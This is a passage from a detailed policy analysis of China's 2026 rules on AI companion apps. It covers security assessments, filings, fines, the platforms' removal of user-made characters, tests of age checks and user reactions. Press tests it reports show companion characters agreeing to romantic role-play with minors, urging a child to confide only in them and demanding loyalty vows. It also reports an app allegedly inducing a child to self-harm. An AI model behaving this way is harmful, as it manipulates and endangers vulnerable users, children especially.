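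The labelling rules protect an older user a little better. Roya News describes widely shared footage of a woman talking to a digital version of her dead son that closely copied his voice and behaviour. A family might want to use such a likeness to hide a death from a frail mother. A provider could not lawfully help them, because Article 18 of the final measures requires it to tell her she is dealing with an AI. The draft rules on digital humans would go further by requiring a label containing the words "digital human" to stay on the screen throughout the conversation.

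### Age or capacity

Dong (董) and Wang (汪) criticise the final measures for sorting users by age alone. They read Article 15 as a response to possible cognitive decline and the risk of emotional manipulation, neither of which begins at a fixed age. The article gives special protection to a healthy 75-year-old but not to a 55-year-old with early dementia. Under the Civil Code, whether someone can make legal decisions depends on both age and mental condition. They add that Vietnam's AI law includes disabled people and people without legal capacity among its vulnerable groups.

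Their solution is to extend the special rules to users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. Providers would guide these users to name a contact, and would need that contact's consent before offering emotional companionship. The authors insist that the contact should only warn and advise, not control access to the service, but under their proposed clause a contact could block access by withholding consent.

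A test of mental capacity would have suited the draft's ban on AI relatives much better than an age limit. It would have protected the woman who thinks her son is on the screen and left the engineer free to talk to a copy of his wife. But companion app providers are poorly equipped to judge capacity, and many people with dementia have no formal ruling for them to check. Legal Affairs Reference's interview with Xin Yanyan identifies how to balance users' autonomy with necessary protection as a question regulators still have to work out in practice.

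## Security assessments, filings and penalties

Under the draft, a provider had to assess its service at certain points and send the report to the CAC office in its province. That office would review the reports every year, check the facts and inspect the company if it saw a need. The five issuing bodies kept this process in the final measures and added fines.

### What triggers an assessment

Article 21 of the draft listed four specific triggers in the CAC's Chinese text, plus any others the CAC might set later:

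- the provider launches a human-like interactive service or adds a related function;
- new technology substantially changes the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may affect national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights, or lacks safety measures.

Any one of these conditions is enough to require a report, so even a small service must submit one when it launches. Alien Chat had far fewer than a million registered users, but its developers would have had to report to the CAC at launch.

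The draft's fourth trigger required a provider to notice that its safeguards were missing and tell the regulator, and careless companies rarely do that. Article 22 of the final measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, no longer mentions missing safeguards or harm to individual rights, but it lets the CAC's national and provincial offices order an assessment themselves. For example, if an office reads in the press that an AI companion encouraged self-harm, it can demand a report without waiting for the company to disclose a problem.

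Neither the draft nor the final measures explicitly require the provider to finish the assessment before launch. Latham & Watkins interprets the final measures as requiring this, which is the safer reading because app stores must check the assessment before they list an app.

### What an assessment can show

Article 22 of the draft required the assessment report to cover the number and ages of users, how long they used the service, how the provider handled emergencies and complaints, and whether it had fixed earlier faults. The provider also had to report its compliance with each article from 8 to 20. Article 23 of the final measures replaces this article-by-article account with broader headings and adds training data and the protection of minors and older people.

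The provider of a new app cannot answer much of this because it has no users, complaints or emergencies to describe, so its first report will mostly contain plans. 马 points out that a companion's long-term memory collects a user's preferences and emotional weaknesses, which makes it possible to manipulate the user in ways that a later content review can hardly detect. Tests on a companion with an empty memory reveal little about how it will treat someone after a year of use.

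The report required at 100,000 monthly users is the first that is sure to contain substantial data. But a service that stays at 90,000 and changes nothing may never have to write it, and one that grows from 100,000 to 10 million crosses no further monthly-user threshold. Article 27 of the final measures requires provincial offices to review reports every year, but it does not require providers to write new ones.

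Providers also assess themselves, and there is no threshold for passing until TC260 finishes its mandatory standard. A company could report that it has a crisis detector without showing how many suicidal users the detector misses. In the People's Daily Overseas Edition article *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), the education professor Yao Rong argues that pop-ups and a minor mode do not prove that a platform has met its duty. He would also look at whether the design draws users into longer conversations and what the platform does once it finds a risk. An inspector could examine both on site. The draft also allowed an on-site audit, but the final measures mention only an inspection.

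### Three other sets of paperwork

The algorithm filing procedure comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company gives the CAC basic information about its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, and reports any changes within ten working days of making them. Article 25 of the draft and Article 26 of the final measures apply this procedure to companion services, and the CAC reviews the filings every year.

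According to 解, 任 and 周, the 2022 rules require filing only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". A private chat with a virtual boyfriend has little capacity to mobilise people, though an app on which users publish characters for each other comes closer. The final measures do not specify whether every companion provider must now file. Latham & Watkins assume that the duty applies only where the 2022 rules already impose it. That reading fits the measures' reference to those rules, but a cautious start-up would file anyway.

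The 2023 measures on generative AI add a second procedure, again for services that could influence public opinion. A company with its own model files it with the national CAC. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with the local office and must display the model's name and number to users. The CAC's (国家网信办) official notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals.

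| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps or functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for August from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Local registrations more than doubled in ten months, so renting a model has become a common way to enter the market.

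Among the 133 national filings of September and October, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted one human-like interactive service, which it did not name. The notice for July and August did not identify any. China may have other lawful companion apps, because an app built on a rented model would appear among the 955 registrations, and older services may have filed before the CAC began to mention the category.

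The third procedure is the ethics review. Latham & Watkins date the new ethics measures to 20 March 2026 and 段 and colleagues date them to 2 April, probably because the ministries issued them on the first date and published them on the second. The measures cover AI work that may pose ethical risks. Organisations have to form a committee that includes experts in technology, ethics and law, and report to a national platform every year.

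CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the August 2025 draft, sets out how a review would work. The project leader describes the algorithm, the data and the expected users, and submits a plan for handling risks, including misuse. At least five committee members meet, decide within 30 days and normally review the project again within a year. A company that cannot form a committee hires an outside service centre. The ministries may have changed these details in the final version.

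Some projects need a second review by outside experts, which under the draft could take another 30 days. 解, 任 and 周 say these include "human-machine fusion systems" with a strong effect on people's emotions, life and health. That term suggests a brain implant more than a chat app. Latham & Watkins leave out "fusion" and describe activities that affect behaviour, emotions or health, which would plainly include companions. A company can skip the outside review if its algorithm or generative AI filing already covered ethics, so the difference matters less than it seems. The company must still do its own review, and Article 9 of the final measures separately requires every companion provider to have a system for one.

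### A start-up on its way to 100,000 users

Suppose a start-up rents a filed model and launches a text-only companion app. The app soon has 5,000 users, later gives its characters a voice, and eventually reaches 100,000 monthly users. For the table, suppose also that the app falls under the algorithm and generative AI rules.

| Moment | Security assessment | Algorithm filing | Generative AI registration |
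|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | First report | New filing | Registration with the local CAC office |
| 5,000 users | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| New voice feature | Second report | Update if the filed details change | Possibly a new registration, if the voice comes from another model |
| 100,000 monthly users | Third report | Nothing | Nothing |

The voice, unlike a new payment button, counts as a related function because it makes the character more like a person. If users can also clone a real person's voice, the separate rules on synthetic media require a consent screen for the cloning.

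The third report is due even if the app has only 300,000 registered users, because meeting either threshold is enough. Neither text specifies whether the company must report again when it passes a million registrations, or when monthly users fall to 90,000 and then recover.

These costs are hardest on small companies, which have fewer users to spread them over. A report that cost 50,000 yuan to prepare would come to 10 yuan per user for a company with 5,000 users and half a yuan for one with 100,000. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at the research firm CCID Consulting, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that compliance costs would rise and that the industry might see a shake-out in the short term. He expects the rules to push companies to compete on their products instead of on traffic, and thinks this will be good for the business in the long run.

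### App stores, the sandbox and summonses

App stores must check a companion app's security assessment and filings before listing it. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. These checks may be the most effective part of the system against small providers, because they can stop an app before anyone uses it and don't require an inspector.

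An app store can confirm that a report exists without being able to judge whether it is true, and it may miss a companion service disguised as an exempt one. Compan ​ion services that run on ordinary websites are not distributed through a store, so its checks don't cover them. The penalty articles in both texts apply only to providers, so a store that neglects its checks could be punished only under other rules.

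Article 27 of the draft and Article 28 of the final measures encourage providers to test their services in an "AI sandbox security service platform", which the CAC is to help build. This sandbox seems to be mainly a technical testing environment, because neither text relaxes the rules for companion providers that use it, as a regulatory sandbox in finance usually does for companies trying out a product. In 郭's report, Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, similarly encourages providers to use it for innovation, testing and evaluation. A start-up could use it to test its crisis detector on simulated suicidal users. The platform would be more attractive if the provincial CAC office accepted the results as part of a security assessment, but neither text provides for that.

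Officials can also summon the head of a company when they find a fairly serious safety risk or after an incident. The draft gave this power to CAC offices at provincial level or above and to other competent authorities. The final measures also name the planning, industry and police authorities, and drop the minimum level for CAC offices. Officials already had this power, as the Zhumengdao case shows. A summons costs the company no money directly, but news of it can alarm users and investors.

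### What "classified and tiered" means

Article 3 of both texts promises "classified and tiered" supervision. In the final measures, some duties do vary.

| What the duty depends on | Duties |
|---|---|
| Size | Assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users; moderation staff and technology to match the service |
| User's age | Ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors; guardian's consent under 14; guidance for older users |
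| Risk | Crisis response; dependence pop-up; assessment of security risks; restricting a dangerous function |
| Field | Extra sector rules for health and finance |
| None of these | Banned content; training data; emergency contacts; AI notice; two-hour reminder; easy exit; complaints; assessment at launch |

The table shows classification but very little tiering. No article assigns a service to a level, and the only numerical threshold for size is 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The largest app in the country has the same list of duties as one that has just passed that threshold, while a student's app with 200 users still needs the emergency contacts, the crisis response and the launch report.

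The duty to match staff to the service is more flexible. A provincial office could expect a large companion app to employ a night team and a very small one to have someone on call. But the measures set no ratio, so a company cannot know in advance whether it has hired enough people.

Most of the risk-based duties depend on the state of an individual user rather than the product. Until something goes wrong, the provider of a companion that never pressures anyone has the same duties as the provider of a possessive one that threatens to kill itself. Under graded duties of the kind 马 proposes, the two providers would have different duties from the start.

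### Fines and stronger penalties

| Situation | Draft Article 29 | Final Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A statute or administrative regulation already sets a penalty | That penalty | That penalty |
| No such penalty exists | Warning, public criticism, order to correct | The same, and possibly a halt to new accounts or other services |
| The provider refuses to correct the fault, or the case is serious | Suspension of the service | Order to stop the service, and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
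| The breach endangers life or health and causes harm | No separate penalty | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Under the final law, the authorities can block a service from taking new users as a first response. In serious cases they can order the service to stop, whereas the draft mentioned only suspension. Latham & Watkins put the highest fine at about $30,000.

The fine amounts come from a 2021 State Council notice, which capped fines in ministry-level rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a breach threatens life, health or financial security and has caused harm. The five bodies set their maximum fines at these two limits, and anything higher would have needed the State Council's approval.

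These sums are trivial for a big company. The smallest internet company covered by 运行监测协调局's *2026年1—5月份互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2026), an industry ministry report, earns 20 million yuan a year. The top fine would be 1% of that, or 0.002% of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion yuan.

Compliance can cost far more than the highest fine. Checking suicide alarms for a million weekly users would take about 19 employees. If each cost 150,000 yuan a year, the team would cost 2.85 million yuan a year, about 14 times the highest fine, so a provider that cared only about fines would not hire them.

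China has no statute devoted to AI, as 贾 and 龙 note, but several of its laws carry much heavier penalties than Article 30. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under these two laws and the Data Security Law, about 40,000 times the Article 30 maximum.

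But these laws mainly punish failures over data, security and illegal content, so the duties specific to companion services carry the weakest fines. A provider that trains its model on a user's messages about antidepressants without separate consent risks a fine set as a share of its turnover. A provider that skips the two-hour reminder, or has a virtual boyfriend beg a user to stay, will usually be fined no more than 100,000 yuan, because only the new measures forbid it.

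For these duties, an order to stop is a more serious threat than a fine. Alien Chat took in 3.63 million yuan in about ten months, so closing it for three weeks would have cost its developers more than the top fine of 200,000 yuan. ByteDance and Alibaba had even less reason to fear that fine, yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that both withdrew user-made characters from their chatbots before the measures took effect. If regulators treated Doubao and its character feature as one service, they could stop the entire app from accepting new users.

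## What companies did and how the rules have been enforced

Three of China's biggest general chatbots lost their AI characters around the time the final measures took effect. Tencent removed the feature from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba set 15 July as its last day on Doubao and Qwen. NetEase Cloud Music shut its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July. Most dedicated companion apps stayed open and tightened their age checks and modes for minors, but reporters soon got past many of the new barriers.

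### What Doubao and Qwen removed

ByteDance announced the closure on the evening of 3 July. According to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), the company cited "product function adjustments" and gave users until 15 October to save their characters' settings and old chats. After that, users could no longer view or restore the data in Doubao, and ByteDance would handle it under its privacy policy. The company advised users to take screenshots or export the text, and suggested its companion app Maoxiang to anyone who wanted a new character. Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance would permanently delete the data on 15 October, but the company did not promise that in its notice.

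Alibaba followed on 4 July and gave Qwen users less time. 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) reports that Alibaba would close human-like interactive characters and user-made ones on 10 July, citing "function upgrade and maintenance", and the rest of the feature on 15 July. Users would lose the settings and chat histories once the characters closed. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) gives the October deadline for both apps, but the other two accounts contradict this for Qwen.

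According to 程's Beijing News report *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), recommended characters still worked in Doubao and Qwen on the afternoon of 15 July, but Doubao no longer let users create new ones. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that Doubao closed the character feature shortly after seven that evening and Qwen did so late that night.

The companies removed other characters as well as virtual partners. Stanciuc lists named assistants and tutors among the characters people could build. In *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, 王智远 notes that no big platform kept its tool-like characters, although the law exempts ordinary tools.

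Ordinary chatbots remained available, and people can still confide in them. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes Wang Meili, a chemistry researcher who asked a chatbot for a hug while she waited for a journal's decision. Zhang Dian, a doctoral student, said he was happy to spend more than ten hours a day with AI. Neither described using a custom character.

### Why it looked like a retreat from AI agents

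The apps called their characters 智能体 (*zhinengti*), which is also the usual Chinese word for an AI agent, software that plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, explains that Chinese product teams use the word for both. A literal translation therefore made it sound as if China's big AI companies were giving up on agents. Both TechNode and Xinhua's English report used the phrase "AI agent features".

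ByteDance was putting more effort into software that does work for people. In late June it introduced paid features in Doubao, mainly for complex office tasks, according to 宋 and 温 (2026) in the National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*.

The word "agent" needed explaining in China too, and 崔 (2026) began a Science and Technology Daily article, *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, by asking how an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at CCID, compared an agent to a digital employee with a role, tools and permissions. That description fits a virtual boyfriend poorly. But Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the closures to long-term memory and role settings, which a work assistant may also need.

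### Why they closed the whole feature

Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba cited the new law as its reason. The shared date strongly suggests a connection, and Alibaba's notice used the law's term "human-like interactive" for some of the characters it removed. The more detailed explanations come from people outside the companies.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told 冯 that the platforms worried about mixed use. A character built as a tool could gain an emotional memory and gradually become a companion. For example, a user could name a character "English tutor" and write in its settings that the tutor is secretly in love with her, which the provider could not tell from the name alone. There were too many user-made characters to check one by one, so the platforms closed the feature to be safe.

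Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that high compliance costs and uncertain risks were the main reasons for the closures. He said companies do not know when a conversation becomes emotional interaction, so they would rather close everything than risk breaking the rules.

The security assessment is a weaker explanation. Tian Feng, who runs an AI research institute, told 冯 that Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user thresholds that trigger one. 王智远 argues that a big platform could not avoid an assessment even by keeping a single tool-like character. But a character that stayed a tool would fall outside the law and should not trigger an assessment. ByteDance has to assess Maoxiang anyway, and the cost of another report would hardly matter to a company of its size.

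王智远's argument about revenue is stronger. Character.AI earned about $30 million in 2025 from 20 million monthly users, or $1.50 each. MiniMax's companion apps, Xingye and its overseas version Talkie, made about $5 per paying user, compared with $56 for the company's Hailuo AI tool. He also says removing the characters hardly affected how much people used Doubao, but he published this nine days before the closure, so it was at best a forecast. Low revenue explains why the companies could easily give up the feature, but it doesn't explain why three of them did so within about two weeks.

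Tian also argues that companies wanted to move the risk of user-made characters out of their main apps. This fits ByteDance well. People can still create characters in Maoxiang, so ByteDance still has to police them, but if regulators ordered Maoxiang to stop operating, Doubao could probably continue.

The closures may not be permanent, though neither ByteDance nor Alibaba promised to bring the characters back. Li writes in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that some platforms suspended their role-play features "pending further review". In *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), Trivium China expected Qwen's feature to stay offline until Alibaba worked out how to comply.

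### What the companion apps changed

Some companies had started changing their apps in the spring, after Southern Metropolis Daily reporters found sexualised characters and modes for minors that users could skip. According to 冯, the CAC office in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had EchoMe removed from app stores in May so that its maker could fix it. The app was still missing from stores on 21 July. MoMood suspended its service on 21 May and was running again with an age check by 14 July.

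Also on 14 July, the Southern Metropolis Daily published *AI拟人化新规前夜* (何欣, 2026), a test of ten apps. All ten had a minor mode, but only two had a way to verify age, and none fully prevented intimate role-play with minors. In several apps, a character first refused to be the reporter's boyfriend, then accepted once the reporter typed that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. A Maoxiang character agreed to play the reporter's father and said, "From now on, tell your innermost thoughts only to me."

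The table combines these results with 冯's report and Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). It shows how five apps worked around 15 July.

| App | Age check for a new user | Minor mode |
|---|---|---|
| EVE | ID check at login | None; adults only |
| MoMood | Asks for age; adults enter a name, ID number and emergency contact | Guardian's details; only English practice or emotional support |
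| Zhumengdao | No immediate ID check; one appears if the user says she is a child | 40 minutes a day; break reminder every 15 minutes; spending limit of 200 yuan a month |
| Maoxiang | No immediate ID check; a warning that users can close if they seem to be under 18 | Study characters on display, but they would not open |
| Xingye | No immediate ID check | Guardian's name, ID number and phone number; few characters; closed from 22:00 to 06:00 |

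Some apps began checking ID when users arrived from Doubao and Qwen. But Beijing Daily's reporter could start using Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao, three of the four apps users discussed most as replacements, without an ID check. The companies may have introduced the checks gradually, since some minors said one appeared after they updated their app.

Zhumengdao also sorted minors into three age groups. Users aged 9 to 15 could choose from a few characters, including one called Praise Simulator. That character had agreed to be 何欣's partner in minor mode and asked for a vow never to love anyone else. Limiting children to approved characters does little good unless the provider has tested how those characters behave when a child asks for romance.

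Maoxiang and Zhumengdao both added the two-hour reminder, but the notices that a character was AI were much less visible. When Beijing Daily tested dozens of characters, it found the notices in small grey text that almost disappeared against the portraits, and no further notice appeared once a chat began. The number Xingye published for complaints about harmful content was out of service when the reporter called.

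A month after the law took effect, the Beijing News tested eight apps for *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026). Two required an ID check but did not compare the user's face with the ID. The other six let users dismiss the minor-mode prompt and carry on as adults. The Beijing News did not name all eight apps, so its results cannot show whether checks had improved since 何欣's test.

Zhou Qi, a student in her last year of middle school, told the Beijing News that when her companion app began to require ID, she used her father's, mother's and sister's numbers. She had used the app for two years and nine months and had four accounts, three of them for adults. She chatted for two or three hours on school days and at least five during holidays, and said her parents did not know.

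Xue argues that providers must check again when a verified adult behaves like a child. If Xue is right, a borrowed ID would not necessarily protect the company behind Zhou's app. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told Beijing Daily that apps could look for accounts used mainly after school and during holidays and ask for occasional face checks. This might catch Zhou, but it could also flag teachers, who keep similar hours.

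### What users lost

China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes several people who used these characters. Cheng Lu cried when she saw Doubao's notice. For a year and a half, during a bad time with her family and studies, she had talked to a character based on a television role. She discussed everything with it, from her money worries to whether to buy water before an exam. Another user, Li Ziyi, had a virtual lover that remembered a week later that she liked crayfish.

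Yang Shuming's boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She created a character based on him by cloning his voice and entering his personality and their shared memories. Its replies were rather formulaic, but they were enough for her. She learned of the closure four days after finishing the character, and said it felt like losing him again.

A woman in Tianjin wrote a memorial post for the "AI husband" she had talked to for two years, according to The Straits Times' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026). Accounts like hers show how much a closure can hurt, but people who cared less about their characters had little reason to post or talk to a reporter.

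Doubao users had 12 days between the notice and the closure, and Qwen users had only six if their characters closed on 10 July. Besides saving their chats, many people wanted to "move house" to another app. On social media they discussed which app to choose, how to rebuild a character's personality there and how to get around the new app's limits. Rival companies bought advertisements to attract them.

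Users also lost characters in apps that stayed open. After one minor told an app that she was under 18, the characters she had talked to for a long time disappeared from her page, and she could not change her answer. Other users found that their characters behaved differently. Wu Han had talked to a "gentle older sister" since October 2024. In April 2026 the character turned cold and refused a hug, saying Wu was too young. Wu suspected the platform had already begun to adjust to the rules.

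By August many users were complaining that their characters had become duller. They told the Beijing News that characters kept asking questions or stood in silence, and that a decent conversation now cost more. One app charged for its most romantic chat mode after five free uses a day. Tighter safety settings may explain some of this, but a company can also weaken its free version to sell the paid one, and users cannot easily tell which is the cause.

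### Enforcement since July

News searches covering August to early December 2026 found no fine, summons, app-store removal or court case under the final measures. None of the reports on companion apps quoted a security assessment. The December ruling on Alien Chat came in a criminal case that predates the measures.

Regulators were more visibly active before 15 July. On 26 June the Shanghai CAC office announced that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 14,000 AI characters. MiniMax, for instance, had taken down characters for gambling and digitally undressing people. The office had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming law.

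The CAC has since dealt with some of the same problems through national campaigns. On 20 July it announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, 彭 reported that day. Its targets included AI software with harmful characters and suggestive replies, and inspectors were also to examine how users enter and leave minor mode. Five days earlier, 彭 had found that an app called Miaowu had added an ID check but still displayed sexualised characters, one of them presented as a 16-year-old girl.

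In September the CAC announced the second phase of its campaign against AI misuse. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) listed harm to minors among the priorities, along with false information, violent or vulgar content and impersonation. On 6 November, *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) reported that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts over the impersonation of public figures. Some of these accounts had posed as celebrities and used emotional messages to win followers, but they were on social media platforms such as Douyin and Kuaishou, not companion apps. The CAC did not cite the final measures.

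Unclear rules may be one reason for the lack of cases. Zhang Linghan told 冯 that there are no numerical standards for deciding when an app has encouraged addiction or when it must intervene in a crisis. On the day the law took effect, the standards official Fan Kefeng told 郭 that the authorities still needed to work out supervision in more detail.

But some of the duties are clear enough to enforce now. Inspectors don't need a numerical standard to check whether an app offers a virtual boyfriend to a user who says they are 12, and newspaper reporters tested for this with ordinary accounts.

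Local offices may also have acted without announcing it. The Yuhang office replied to the Southern Metropolis Daily, whose reporters had exposed EchoMe's problems, and confirmed that it had intervened over the app.

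## How the draft was received

The best-known description of the draft came from Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at NYU School of Law, who told CNBC that it "highlights a leap from content safety to emotional safety" compared with earlier Chinese rules (Wilkins, *China Planning Crackdown on AI That Harms Mental Health of Users*). Ma also called the draft the world's first attempt to regulate AI's human-like qualities, although New York and California had already passed laws on AI companions.

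The phrase soon lost its attribution to Ma. IBTimes UK's *China Cracks Down on AI* made the same point as its own claim, and Creative Collaboration's *China wants to regulate AI's emotional impact* (2025) attributed the phrase to Chinese regulators. But Li Qiangzhi's official commentary, as Geopolitechs summarises it, uses different terms: human dignity, dependence, and the protection of life and safety.

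### Was it a leap to "emotional safety"?

Ma claims that earlier rules dealt with what a chatbot generates, while the draft also dealt with how it affects the user's feelings. The draft's duties on dependence, manipulation and crises support this claim. For example, its ban on emotional manipulation could have covered a companion chatbot's plea for the user to stay, even if the plea contained nothing obscene or political. Singer and Sheehan call the draft a "significant expansion" of China's AI governance, well beyond its early focus on internet content controls. *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, by the law firm William Fry, similarly describes psychological harm and emotional dependency as "first-order safety issues" in the draft.

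However, the CAC was still concerned with content safety. Article 7 of the draft began with national security, ethnic unity and rumours, and mentioned emotional manipulation only in its fifth item. This order is weak evidence on its own, because Chinese rules often open this way. The first article of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, mentions core socialist values and national security before users' rights. The revision is better evidence, because the five issuing bodies lengthened the list of banned political content and removed several of the draft's duties concerning users' emotions. Jiang's report on the CAC's announcement of the final measures mentioned no banned content other than political content.

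The concern with addiction also predated the draft. Besides requiring a minor mode, the 2022 rules barred companies from using algorithms that induce users of any age to become addicted or overspend. The draft's new requirement was that providers assess individual users' emotions, including adults', and respond to what they found.

The security assessment, regulators' main tool for checking companies, has changed less than Ma's phrase suggests. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence under the final measures. A dependence problem might appear only indirectly, in figures on hours of use or in the general review of safety measures.

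"Leap" is therefore too strong a word. The CAC added emotional safety to content safety, and the final measures kept only part of what it added. In *AI Companionship Without Manipulation* (Fang, Dong and Yuan, 2026), lawyers at Zhong Lun call the result a "relationship-safety framework". That term fits the final text better, since the ban on excessive catering to users concerns their relationships with other people as well as their attachment to the AI.

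### Support and criticism

Officials presented the rules as a way to protect users and help the industry grow. In April 2026 a CAC official listed four concerns: harm to minors, online information security, people's health and safety, and "deeper ethical problems". Jiang's account of those remarks does not mention emotional dependence. By July, when the measures took effect, Xinhua was describing their aim as curbing emotional dependency.

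Chen Liang, dean of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, made the economic case for the rules in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Chen expects them to turn companies away from maximising immersion and engagement and towards products with real social value. That would be a big change for the industry. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI 'Boyfriends' and 'Girlfriends'* cites MiniMax's listing prospectus, which showed that users of Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps. Chen does not explain how a companion company would replace the income it lost if users spent less time on its apps.

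Xin Yanyan, the Fudan researcher, supports the rules for a different reason. She told Legal Affairs Reference that users who seem to receive emotional healing are giving companies their emotional data and labour for nothing. By that argument, the final measures are weaker than the draft on an important point, because far fewer messages require separate consent before companies can train on them.

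Lawyers and commentators, rather than named companies, made most of the published objections in China. Zhao Wenya, the Beijing lawyer who doubted that algorithms could reliably recognise suicidal intent, called the safety duties "very strict". 贾 and 龙 of Han Kun expected higher costs and less freedom over content, since a regulator could punish a provider whenever its AI said the wrong thing. They also found the bans hard to apply to pictures, where a colour or small detail may have a hidden meaning. They were unsure when a change to a service was "major" enough to require a new security assessment, and noted that the draft exempted nobody from assessments. Geopolitechs worried most about the loss of training data, and expected the rules on minors to be a serious problem for start-ups making AI companions or toys.

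Some foreign coverage discussed surveillance and political control. The Decoder highlighted the duty to monitor users' emotional states and levels of addiction. IBTimes UK raised censorship, and *China Issues Draft Rules for AI Simulating Human Personality* mentioned scrutiny as another way to tighten political control.

The surveillance objection is the stronger of the two. Chinese chatbots already had to filter political content under the 2023 measures on generative AI, so the draft mostly extended existing censorship to more intimate conversations. A company's record of who is lonely, dependent or suicidal would have been new. Officials could have asked for records during an inspection, though the draft did not require providers to give the state a list of such users. Article 23 was ambiguous and might have required providers to report individual users in danger.

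Supporters and critics sometimes judge the same feature differently. In her paper on the draft, Xin writes that the Chinese approach recognises users' vulnerability and builds social values into the design of AI. She regards this as protection, though someone who does not share those values could reasonably call it control.

Abroad, Wilkins welcomed the draft, contrasting it with the approach of governments that let untested chatbots talk to vulnerable people. Just Security recommended that American lawmakers treat emotional dependency as a risk in its own right for users of all ages, preferably in federal law. It advised against copying China's system because the two countries' institutions and attitudes to speech differ too much. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* was more wary and described the draft as part of Beijing's effort to shape AI rules worldwide.

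Users reacted most visibly in July 2026, when some mourned their lost characters and others were angry. Some parents of young children said they were relieved. These reactions came from people with strong feelings about the closures and do not show what most users thought of the draft, which might have let many adults keep their companions.

### What the final measures did about the objections

Many changes in the final measures match these objections, though that does not prove that the objections caused them.

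| Objection to the draft | Final measures |
|---|---|
| "Emotional interaction" is too vague. | Partly met: the interaction must be "sustained", but no threshold says when it is. |
| Companies would lose their training data. | Largely met: only sensitive personal information needs separate consent. |
| A stranger entering a private chat could make a crisis worse, as Daum warned. | Met: human takeover is now optional. |
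| Software cannot reliably recognise suicidal intent. | Left: providers must still respond to clear statements of it. |
| Providers would monitor users' emotions. | Partly met: the explicit duty to assess emotions has gone, but providers must still be able to warn of dependence. |
| Parents could erase a teenager's chats. | Partly met: the measures no longer give parents this power, but another law may. |
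| Nobody is exempt from security assessments. | Left: even a very small companion service must submit one. |
| The rules tighten political control. | Left: the list of banned political content is longer. |

### Dong and Wang's case for "precise regulation"

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, legal scholars at Xiamen University, wrote the fullest critique of the final measures, though they want safety to come first when it cannot be reconciled with growth. They also cite Chinese press reports from June 2025 that the Zhumengdao app had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. That allegation is far more serious than the vulgar content usually given as the reason for the app's summons.

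Dong and Wang want "precise regulation", an idea they borrow from finance. By this they mean that regulators should obtain reliable evidence cheaply, act on it quickly and treat different risks differently. They find three faults in the measures by this standard and make four proposals.

They first object that "emotional interaction" is too abstract. They propose a tighter general definition with lists of what it includes and excludes. It would cover AI pets, virtual idols that form lasting bonds with users, and non-medical emotional counselling, but not research systems closed to the public.

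The best reply is that Article 2 already contains examples and exemptions, and that a technical standard can settle the details better than a longer list. Hong Yanqing's test shows what such a standard might contain, but also how easily a technical definition can fail to serve the rules' purpose. The reply would be more convincing if the standard were ready. Until then, Dong and Wang's lists would help companies with the obvious cases, but not with a general chatbot that gradually becomes someone's confidant.

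The second criticism is that the measures do not distinguish direct providers from indirect ones, such as model suppliers. Dong and Wang would tie a supplier's responsibility to what it knew. They would also require it to ban emotional manipulation in its terms of service, detect plainly dangerous uses, limit or monitor access to prevent abuse, and warn or cut off a customer whose app posed a significant risk.

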